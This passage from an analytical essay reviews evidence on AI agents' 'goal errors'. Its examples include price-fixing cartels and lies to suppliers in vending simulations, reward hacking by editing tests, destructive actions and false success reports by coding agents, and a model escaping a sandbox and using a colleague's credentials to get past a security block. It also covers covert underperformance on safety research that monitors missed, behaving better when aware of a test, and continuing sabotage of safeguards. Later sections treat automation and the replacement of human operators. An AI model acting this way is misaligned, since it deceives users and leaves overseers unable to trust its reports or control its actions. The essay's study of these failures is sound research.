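The samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 versus 4 would still occur about one time in ten. The arena result comes from only five runs.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs found that this does not fully explain the difference, because coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails. Together, these figures imply that Fable 5 sent more than twelve times as many emails about coordination as Opus 4.8. It is hard to know how far to correct for volume, since an agent trying to build a cartel has a reason to write more.

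A more serious difficulty is that the agents may have done what their users asked, in which case there was no goal error. They were told to make as much money as possible, and Opus 4.8 noted before joining one cartel that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordinating prices. But few real owners who ask for the highest profit want an agent to break the law for them, and Fable 5 had identified the practice as illegal without being told. The instructions also cannot explain why GPT-5.5 turned down the cartels that Opus 4.8 joined in the same games. A useful further test would be to forbid price-fixing explicitly and see which models stop.

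It is also unclear what the models would do in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better. Lukas Petersson, who co-wrote the original paper, argues that this offers little reassurance, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can distinguish tests from real work as reliably.

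Knowing about the test can also improve a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study, and the comparison covers one task. Still, a simulation could make an agent look worse than it is, because the agent believes nobody will get hurt, or better, because it believes it is being watched.

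This problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 32% of test conversations with Opus 5 and 43% with Mythos 5.2.

### Capability or training

The table lists the models roughly in order of release. The balances come from games without competitors, while the conduct comes from all of Andon Labs' tests.

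| Model | Average final balance | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Never accepted | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, often as the instigator | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it | None found |
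| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six arena games | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected about 30 times | Yes |

Price-fixing in Claude models fell with Opus 4.8, rose with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5, within about eight months. General capability did not rise and fall in this way, so differences in training are the more likely cause. The rival models in the arena also changed, and price-fixing requires willing partners. But Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing and decided against it, so a lack of partners cannot be the whole explanation.

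Agents can earn high profits without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, while Fable 5 finished behind both of its arena rivals despite its cartels. Lying to suppliers may be harder to remove than price-fixing, since Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices but still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the first OpenAI model to lie to suppliers.

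A developer's own tests may not reveal this behavior. Five days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception of its recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic used its standard audits, while Andon Labs put the model in a year-long contest for money.

### Misconduct that takes skill

To run a cartel, an agent has to offer rivals terms they will accept, remember the agreed price for weeks and notice when someone undercuts it. The 2025 agents that forgot their own orders could hardly have managed this, so if such agents formed no cartels, that would be weak evidence that their aims were good. Similarly, the weakest robot planners rarely endangered anyone, because their plans rarely worked.

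This kind of goal error requires skill, but some of the other misconduct requires very little. Ignoring refund requests is easy, for example, and Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that even simple pricing algorithms can push prices up, so high prices don't prove that an agent has the wrong goal. The evidence for a goal error is that the agent knew the practice was wrong and went ahead.

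Andon Labs similarly counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Otherwise, the agent may have misremembered.

An agent's reasons matter even when it behaves well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused, it apparently did so to avoid punishment, and an agent with that motive might collude if it expected no punishment.

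Fable 5 may have had a similar motive. Andon Labs speculates that the model decided which acts to avoid based on how easily others could detect them, since it lied and colluded but would not commit outright fraud.

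## Coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI: fewer harmful acts, and those that remain

Coding agents write and change software, often with access to a company's files and servers, so their misconduct can do real damage. Anthropic and OpenAI use these agents for their own work and have tested several generations of them. Their reports are among the best evidence on whether goal errors decline, though most of this evidence comes from companies testing their own products.

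### Editing the test instead of the program

Programmers check software with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a calendar program so that all twelve of its tests pass. The agent runs them and finds one failure, because the program gives February 2028 only 28 days instead of 29. It tries to correct the leap-year rule, but each attempt makes another test fail. So it changes the expected answer in the test file from 29 to 28 and reports that the problem is fixed. All twelve tests now pass, but the program still gets every leap year wrong.

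A coding agent is reward hacking when it makes a failing test pass without fixing the code. It might delete the test or, if the test checks the length of February 2028, add a special case that returns 29 for that month and no other. When a model learns to code by reinforcement learning, a program often runs the tests and rewards the model if they pass. An undetected shortcut gets the same reward as a real fix, so training can make both more likely. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, delete failing tests during training.

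Changing a test is sometimes right, because tests can be faulty. An agent that wrongly believes a test is faulty makes a knowledge error, but one that knows the program is still broken and reports success anyway makes a goal error.

Skill affects reward hacking in two opposite ways. A more skilled agent can usually repair the program, so it needs a shortcut less often. But it is also better at finding shortcuts, such as a copy of the solution that someone left on the machine. In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks, looks for a shortcut only when it can't do the work honestly, and takes half of the shortcuts it finds.

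| | Weak agent | Strong agent, same tasks | Strong agent, harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks it cannot do honestly | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Shortcuts it finds | 12 (20%) | 12 (80%) | 48 (80%) |
| Shortcuts it takes | 6 | 6 | 24 |

On the same tasks, the two effects cancel out. If users then give the strong agent harder work, it cheats four times as often as the weak one, although it is no more willing to cheat. Only making agents less willing to cheat would lower the rate in all three columns, and greater skill does not do that.

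Anthropic measured several forms of reward hacking when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The first column of the next table covers difficult coding problems on which earlier models had often cheated. The next two cover impossible tasks, where the agent can only give up or cheat. In one version of these tasks, the agent has instructions not to write code that merely satisfies the tests, and to report if the task is unreasonable.

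| Model | Cheated on difficult tasks | Cheated on impossible tasks | Cheated on impossible tasks when asked not to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

The last two rows may show both effects of skill. Opus 4.5, a larger and more capable model than Haiku 4.5, never cheated on the difficult tasks, while Haiku did so 6% of the time. But on the impossible tasks, Opus cheated nearly twice as often as Haiku. These are only two models, and their training may differ in other ways.

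The improvement over Opus 4.1 is real but probably smaller than the difference in the first column. Anthropic picked those problems partly because Opus 4.1 had cheated on them, which makes that model look worse than it would on a fresh set. On the impossible tasks, cheating fell only from 80% to 55%. When explicitly asked not to cheat, Opus 4.5 still did so in about a third of cases, and ignorance of what the user wanted cannot explain those.

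Mythos Preview later cheated on impossible tasks slightly less than all of Anthropic's previous models, with and without such a request.

As its models became more skilled during this period, Anthropic also changed how it trained them. In many coding exercises, it tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable in that exercise, a technique called inoculation prompting. The aim is to stop the habit from spreading, since a model that cheats with permission should be less likely to learn that breaking rules is a good way to succeed elsewhere.

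### Destructive actions and false reports

Cheating on a test mainly harms the person who relies on the program, but an agent with access to shared computers can harm many people at once. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

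Mythos Preview took destructive actions at a rate of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the model's system card. The figures are second-hand, but Anthropic's own finding of a "uniquely low rate" of reckless or destructive actions in Mythos Preview supports the downward trend. Anthropic also found that when such actions did happen, their consequences were more dramatic.

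To test Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic collected real internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive act, had different models continue for up to eight actions, and had another model rate the results. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, and both did so more often than Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused tended to be more widespread, affecting shared databases, for example, and not just local code.

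This test uses situations chosen because they tempt agents to act destructively, so its scores are weak evidence of how often agents destroy things in everyday work. Anthropic flagged 1% to 2% of sessions for such acts and says they remained rare in absolute terms.

Anthropic also tests whether a model admits that its work has failed. It shows the model the log of a coding job with clear signs of failure, such as a failed test, as if the model had just done the job. It then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looks great. A summary counts as dishonest if it does not mention the failure. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, gives the rates of dishonest summaries in Anthropic's chart as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic confirms that previous models were dishonest more than half the time and that Opus 4.8 did slightly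 better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic chose logs that had already led a model to mislead its user, so the high rates for older models overstate how often they mislead users in everyday use. The newer models were tested on the same logs, so this choice does not explain the improvement.

| Model | Destructive or reckless actions | Dishonest summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model two generations before Mythos Preview | 25% | – |
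| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Well above Mythos 5 | 65.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Slightly below Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Similar to Mythos Preview, with wider damage | 4.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | – | Some false claims about its own code |

The entries in the middle column come from several tests, so they show only the broad order. The last row comes from peralice, who gave Fable 5.2 a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. It hardly cheated on most of the tasks and cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 misreported some of the numbers in its own code, which made its solutions look different from what they were. Its answers seemed so honest that peralice first suspected a fault in the automatic grader.

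Progress between releases was uneven, as with price-fixing in the vending simulations. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, but the company found it about as well behaved overall as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. It was also slightly more likely than either to improvise when given an impossible task on a computer desktop. For example, a model asked to forward an email that doesn't exist might write one and send it. In real work at Anthropic, Mythos 5 once falsely reported that it had tested a piece of work from end to end.

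Some weaknesses in agents' reports reflect judgement rather than dishonesty. In one test, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were both honest about a script that treated missing ages as zero, which lowered the average. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and told the user. Mythos 5 left it in place but reported that two of the 42 records had no age and were distorting the result.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers wanted, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients may be in greater danger because they attempt harder climbs and go to more dangerous places.

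The argument has three parts. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, especially if it is good at breaking into computer systems. Its methods are often hard for ordinary users to follow, and it is so reliable that users give it more freedom and check it less.

If an agent made a tenth as many errors as its predecessor on the same work, but each error did twenty times as much harm, the total harm would double.

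| | Older agent | Newer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful acts per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Hours of work lost per harmful act | 1 | 20 |
| Hours lost per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 20 |

The newer agent does twice as much harm per task. If the company also gives it three times as many tasks because it is reliable, the total harm is six times as great.

A trial would probably give the opposite impression. Over 1,000 tasks, the older agent has a 63% chance of at least one harmful act, and the newer one has less than a 10% chance. A team that tried both would most likely see a harmful act from the older agent and none from the newer one, and might reasonably decide to check the newer one less.

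The arithmetic shows only that the risk can rise. Nobody has published a measure of harm per error, and the twentyfold rise is an assumption. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. Greater skill can raise the second chance to 100% at most, so if half of the older agent's attempts already succeed, skill can no more than double the success rate. Most of a twentyfold rise would then have to come from higher stakes, which the people who assign the work largely control.

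Some evidence supports the argument. Every severe incident that Anthropic described involved early versions of Mythos Preview, which it already considered less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Opus 4.6. A tester asked one of these versions to escape a closed test computer. It did, and without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several public websites. Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved.

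The June test of destructive actions also fits the analogy in part. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which are better than Opus 4.8 at finding and exploiting security flaws, took destructive actions more often. Every model faced the same situations, so harder assignments cannot explain the difference. But the guide in the analogy is more careful than the novice, whereas these models were less careful than Opus 4.8. This suggests that worse choices contributed to the result, as well as greater capability.

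The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the admission one of the most important sentences in the system card. Anthropic still estimated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it asked early customers not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

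### Acts the model represents as wrong

Anthropic looked inside its models for evidence of whether an agent that destroys something has misunderstood its instructions or knows it is doing wrong. Its researchers partly translated the models' internal activity during some of the worst episodes into short descriptions. In Mythos Preview, they often found signs of ideas such as rule violation and concealment during the act, even when the model's written reasoning did not mention them.

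They found the same in Mythos 5. In one case, a user asked Mythos 5 about an image missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail, while the translation of its internal activity repeatedly labelled the description as fabricated. In another case, the model had to submit code, but a security rule blocked the usual route. The model found another employee's credentials, wrote in its reasoning that using them was "ethically questionable", and used them.

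The second case is clear evidence of a goal error, because the model stated its doubt and continued. The first is less certain. Anthropic warns that its translations can be false, and that they show which ideas a model associates with its situation, which may not be what it is reasoning about. A model might also represent a rule violation while believing that the rule does not apply. The researchers concentrated on suspicious episodes, so their results do not show what proportion of destructive acts are done knowingly.

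Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing a hidden goal of their own. In nearly every case, they seemed to be trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means. These acts resemble the violations that Reason described, and better knowledge of the rules would not prevent them.

### GPT-6 Astra's unfinished safety research

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", as quoted by the publication Transformer. One new test gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reported 0% for Astra. The company also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. In the vending simulation, Astra earned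 the highest profit without any known lies.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

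OpenAI staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared its results on matched coding tasks, presented as safety research in one version and as research to make AI more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version, compared with about 16% in the capabilities version, and did not tell the user that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

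The fall from 16% to 10% means that Astra left undone about three eighths of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. The tasks were matched, so it evidently had the skill to do them. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, so the goal error was that Astra hid its refusal.

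OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The model may instead have done the task badly unintentionally, because it spent its effort deliberating over whether to do it, but that would not easily explain why it abandoned solutions that already worked.

This kind of error is unusually hard to detect from a single run. Astra failed most items in both versions, so a reviewer looking at one failure would probably blame missing knowledge or a bad plan. OpenAI's automatic monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. Counts of agents' failures by type, like those for office tasks, could therefore misclassify some goal errors, and would do so more often as agents got better at disguising refusals as honest failures.

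Capability alone does not necessarily produce such behaviour, and a weaker model had already shown something similar. In a 2025 test, Anthropic asked its models to write a program that would flag certain content, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the program's purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 secretly wrote a useless version 0.8% of the time, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never did. At OpenAI, however, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, so training intended to improve a model can also introduce a goal error.

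### Better behaviour or better-behaved tests

This evidence could mean that training is gradually removing goal errors, or that the tests no longer reveal those that remain, partly because models detect when they are being tested.

Models do notice when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at telling tests from real work when asked. So a model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it. From readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. The stricter measure that cheema reports counts only awareness that shaped the model's choices. By that measure, the share was still 36% for Opus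 5.5 and then 43% for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's Astra expressed far more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which independently tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its test results much less informative, according to Transformer.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real work. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, then

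true error rate = measured error rate / (1 − a)

If the newer model recognised 43% of the tests and behaved well in all of those, its true error rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one. A dishonesty rate of 4.6% would become 8%, still far below Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%. For there to have been no improvement, the model would have to recognise about 93% of the tests. Test awareness could therefore hide a substantial part of the remaining errors, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall unless the published measures miss most cases of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

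The calculation also assumes that awareness always improves behaviour. It did for Fable 5.2, which cheated far less on one task when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Models can behave much worse when they believe they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the misconfigured test computers were connected to the internet. People had given the models false information, so the incidents involved at least a knowledge error. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic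 harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain.

Anthropic's search for similar cases is some of the better evidence that severe misconduct is rare. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But it covered mostly tests and training, so it could not show how agents behave for customers.

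Monitoring real work avoids much of the problem with artificial tests. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, automatic monitors found clear attempts to conceal wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, all from early versions. But this rate includes only attempts the monitors could recognise, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance.

Some tests still find serious problems, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The UK institute found another by giving Mythos Preview a record in which the model had apparently begun to sabotage its own safeguards. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. The institute also saw an increased rate of continuing in Mythos 5. Both models rarely started such sabotage on their own, so a test that only waited for them to misbehave would have missed this weakness.

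Training has probably made the familiar goal errors, including crude cheating and false reports of success, much less common. The declines appear in several tests and are too large for plausible amounts of test awareness to explain entirely. The evidence of a decline is much weaker for goal errors that nobody has yet designed a test for. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most internal use for 24 hours of safety testing, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only after employees had begun working with the model. OpenAI likewise learned of Astra's underperformance because its staff noticed something wrong in their own research.

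## Safety claims that rest on replacing human operators

Safety arguments for replacing human operators are usually based only on the problems people cause, and leave out the problems they catch. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming, although the company's automatic monitors mostly missed it.

### Air taxis without pilots

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an electric air taxi that flies itself. Its 2021 white paper, quoted by the aviation news site The Air Current, cited a Boeing finding that human error causes about 80% of aeroplane accidents, and said autonomous systems would "help eliminate these errors". Elsewhere, Wisk says that by eliminating pilot error, "we're inherently making a safer system".

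The claim rests on more than the 80% figure. In *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation*, Lovgren, Wisk's head of autonomy, points out that a pilot has to control the aircraft, talk to air traffic controllers, avoid other traffic and watch for faults all at once, and that flying became safer as cockpits became more automated. Wisk's *Autonomous Flight* says the aircraft combines proven technology such as autopilots with procedure-based software, not "a black box of AI", and that a supervisor on the ground can send it new commands.

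In its strongest form, the claim requires only that the machine prevent more accidents than it causes, and the machine has the advantage of never being tired or distracted. Cockpit automation's safety record is evidence for this, but pilots were on board throughout, so the record shows how safe automation and pilots are together.

### Adding up the accidents

Suppose human pilots have 100 accidents over some number of flights, and investigators attribute 80 of them to human error. If machines then fly the same flights,

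accidents = accidents not removed + accidents from new errors + lost rescues

The remaining accidents are the 20 with causes other than human error, plus any caused by human errors that the machine also makes. Lost rescues are accidents that pilots used to prevent and the machine does not. In this invented example, pilots prevent 1,000 accidents for every 100 that happen.

| | Not removed | New errors | Lost rescues | Total |
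| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human errors disappear, at no cost | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Three quarters of them disappear, at no cost | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The machine also makes new errors and misses 1% of rescues | 40 | 15 | 10 | 65 |
| The same, but it misses 5% of rescues | 40 | 15 | 50 | 105 |

A machine that removes three quarters of the human-error accidents prevents 60, so 60 accidents from new errors would cancel the gain. If the machine also misses 1% of rescues, 50 accidents from new errors would be enough to cancel it. The 80% figure sets a limit on how many accidents replacing operators can remove, but it doesn't measure new errors or lost rescues.

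The human rate of 100 may also be the wrong baseline. In January 2020, a helicopter crash near Los Angeles killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. The pilot had continued flying by sight into cloud and become disoriented, which presumably would not happen to software. But The Air Current points out that the area had no practical system for helicopters to fly on instruments, and that the pilot was under pressure to complete the trip. Self-flying air taxis would need such a system, which would also make piloted helicopters safer. If the system alone cut the human rate from 100 to 70, replacing pilots with a machine that has 65 accidents would prevent 5 accidents, not 35.

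New errors often begin with the people who design the machine. IEEE Spectrum describes a June 2022 crash in which a driverless Cruise car began a left turn, then braked in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius was going too fast to turn and hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both, although no part had broken. The National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time* reports the same pattern in aviation, where automation causes trouble much more often when it meets circumstances its designers did not foresee than when it fails outright. Testing components for faults would therefore miss many new errors.

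### Rescues that nobody counts

*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) estimates how much accident statistics leave out. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. But pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, according to a working group of regulators and industry. That would be 48.8 million flights, or about 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

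ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the American airline pilots' union, describes these as 157,000 occasions on which pilots "intervened to keep flights safe". This overstates the result. Many of the malfunctions might have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them, and nobody knows how many would have ended in an accident. When NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration tested crews of different sizes in a Boeing 737 simulator, Kramer noted that there were few or no data on how many accidents crews avert.

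The ratio still shows how small the fraction of interventions that prevented an accident could be and still matter. If it was one in 157,000, pilots prevented as many accidents as they contributed to. If it was about one in 12,600, they prevented 1,000 accidents for every 100 that happened, as the table assumes. Better automation could handle some of these malfunctions itself, so replacing pilots would not necessarily lead to every accident they had prevented.

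*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) found that aviation's reporting systems record failures but seldom record what people did to prevent them. Pilots and controllers also saw coping with routine disturbances as simply their job, and so not worth reporting. Yet in a survey of airport tower controllers, 92% said they adapted to changing conditions at least once a day, and 75% said that at least once a week they made decisions that no procedure specified. These figures are self-reported, so they may be too high.

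Designers who look only at records of failures may try to protect a system from its operators. Holbrook and Null (2023) warn in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that such designs can leave operators unable to step in when something goes wrong.

Operators also often correct their own errors before harm results. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions a mile. Readers objected that few of those decisions are matters of life and death, and that drivers correct most bad decisions with the next one. The objection is fair, so a machine could make fewer errors than a driver and still crash more often if it recovered from them less well.

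### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Many companies have someone watch the machine so that a person can still step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often works badly. Her main examples were industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could specify and left the rest to the operators.

An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. But manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, whereas someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information.

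After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

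A machine that makes no errors could still increase the total number of failures, as an invented example shows. An operator deals with 200 faults a year and mishandles two, one of them among the ten hardest. A machine then takes over the 190 easier faults and handles them all correctly. The operator, now out of practice, mishandles three of the remaining ten, so failures rise from two a year to three.

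Fading manual skill matters less in Wisk's design, because the person on the ground sends commands that the aircraft carries out. But that person would still have to stay alert through uneventful flights and, if something went wrong, quickly understand what had happened. According to New Atlas, one supervisor will watch up to three aircraft.

*Why Direct to Autonomy*, from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, argues for full autonomy on the grounds that people are poor passive back-ups. It cites the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the safety driver did not stop the car. This is a good argument against partial automation, but a machine with no human back-up has to prevent by itself all the accidents that an operator would have prevented.

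The same issue now arises in software operations, where engineers take turns being on call to repair failures. Boris Tane, who founded a company to automate this work, proposes that AI agents respond first and call a person only for truly new problems. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects the agents to fix many failures, but fears that they will one day make a complicated failure worse before anyone joins in, leaving people to work out both the original fault and what the agents did. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because Tane's plan depends on agents calling for help when they need it, and none of the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested detected even half the missing information in software tasks.

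### One flaw in every copy

Human operators mostly fail at different times, but copies of one model can all fail together. If 1,000 independent operators each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail each day. If 1,000 copies of one model share a flaw, and each day there is a 1% chance that conditions trigger it in every copy, all 1,000 fail at once on about one day in 100.

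| | Independent operators | Copies with a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of a day with more than 20 failures | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Failures on the worst likely day | 20 or so | 1,000 |

The averages are the same, but a city or company that can cope with 10 failures a day may not cope with 1,000 at once. The shared flaw is also harder to find in advance, since a one-day trial would show no failures 99 times in 100. On a smaller scale, about 20 Cruise cars in San Francisco lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a traffic jam, trapping another driver among them.

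Real cases lie between these extremes, because people share training and weather, and copies of a model meet different situations. One update can repair every copy of a model, but a faulty update can also reach every copy, as Waymo's school bus release nearly did.

### Whether better models make the same mistakes

Using different models would help if they made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

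similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Unrelated errors would score 0. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

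The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Across nine models that graded other models' answers, those more similar to the judge also got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

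Later work supports the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used far more models and found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same wrong answer more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. With independent errors, even 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would have reached about 98% by voting.

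*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different developers. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters would reduce the variance of the error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% at 0.2.

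The evidence for this trend has two weaknesses. Most of it comes from multiple-choice tests, which are unlike an agent's work. Also, when the answer key is wrong, good models are marked wrong together for giving the right answer, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve.

As models become more capable, their errors may become fewer but more similar, which could make a second model less useful as a check. Suppose two weak models each get 40 questions in 100 wrong, including 10 with the same wrong answer, and two strong models each get 10 wrong, including 6 with the same wrong answer. Checking one model against the other by comparing answers would miss 25% of a weak model's errors and 60% of a strong model's, even though the number of missed errors falls from 10 to 6.

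### How much testing a claim needs

A company that has seen no accidents in testing can only put an upper bound on the true accident rate. If each mile carries a risk F of an accident, the chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − F)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−FN). This falls to 5% when FN is about 3, so after N miles without an accident, the 95% upper bound on F is about 3/N.

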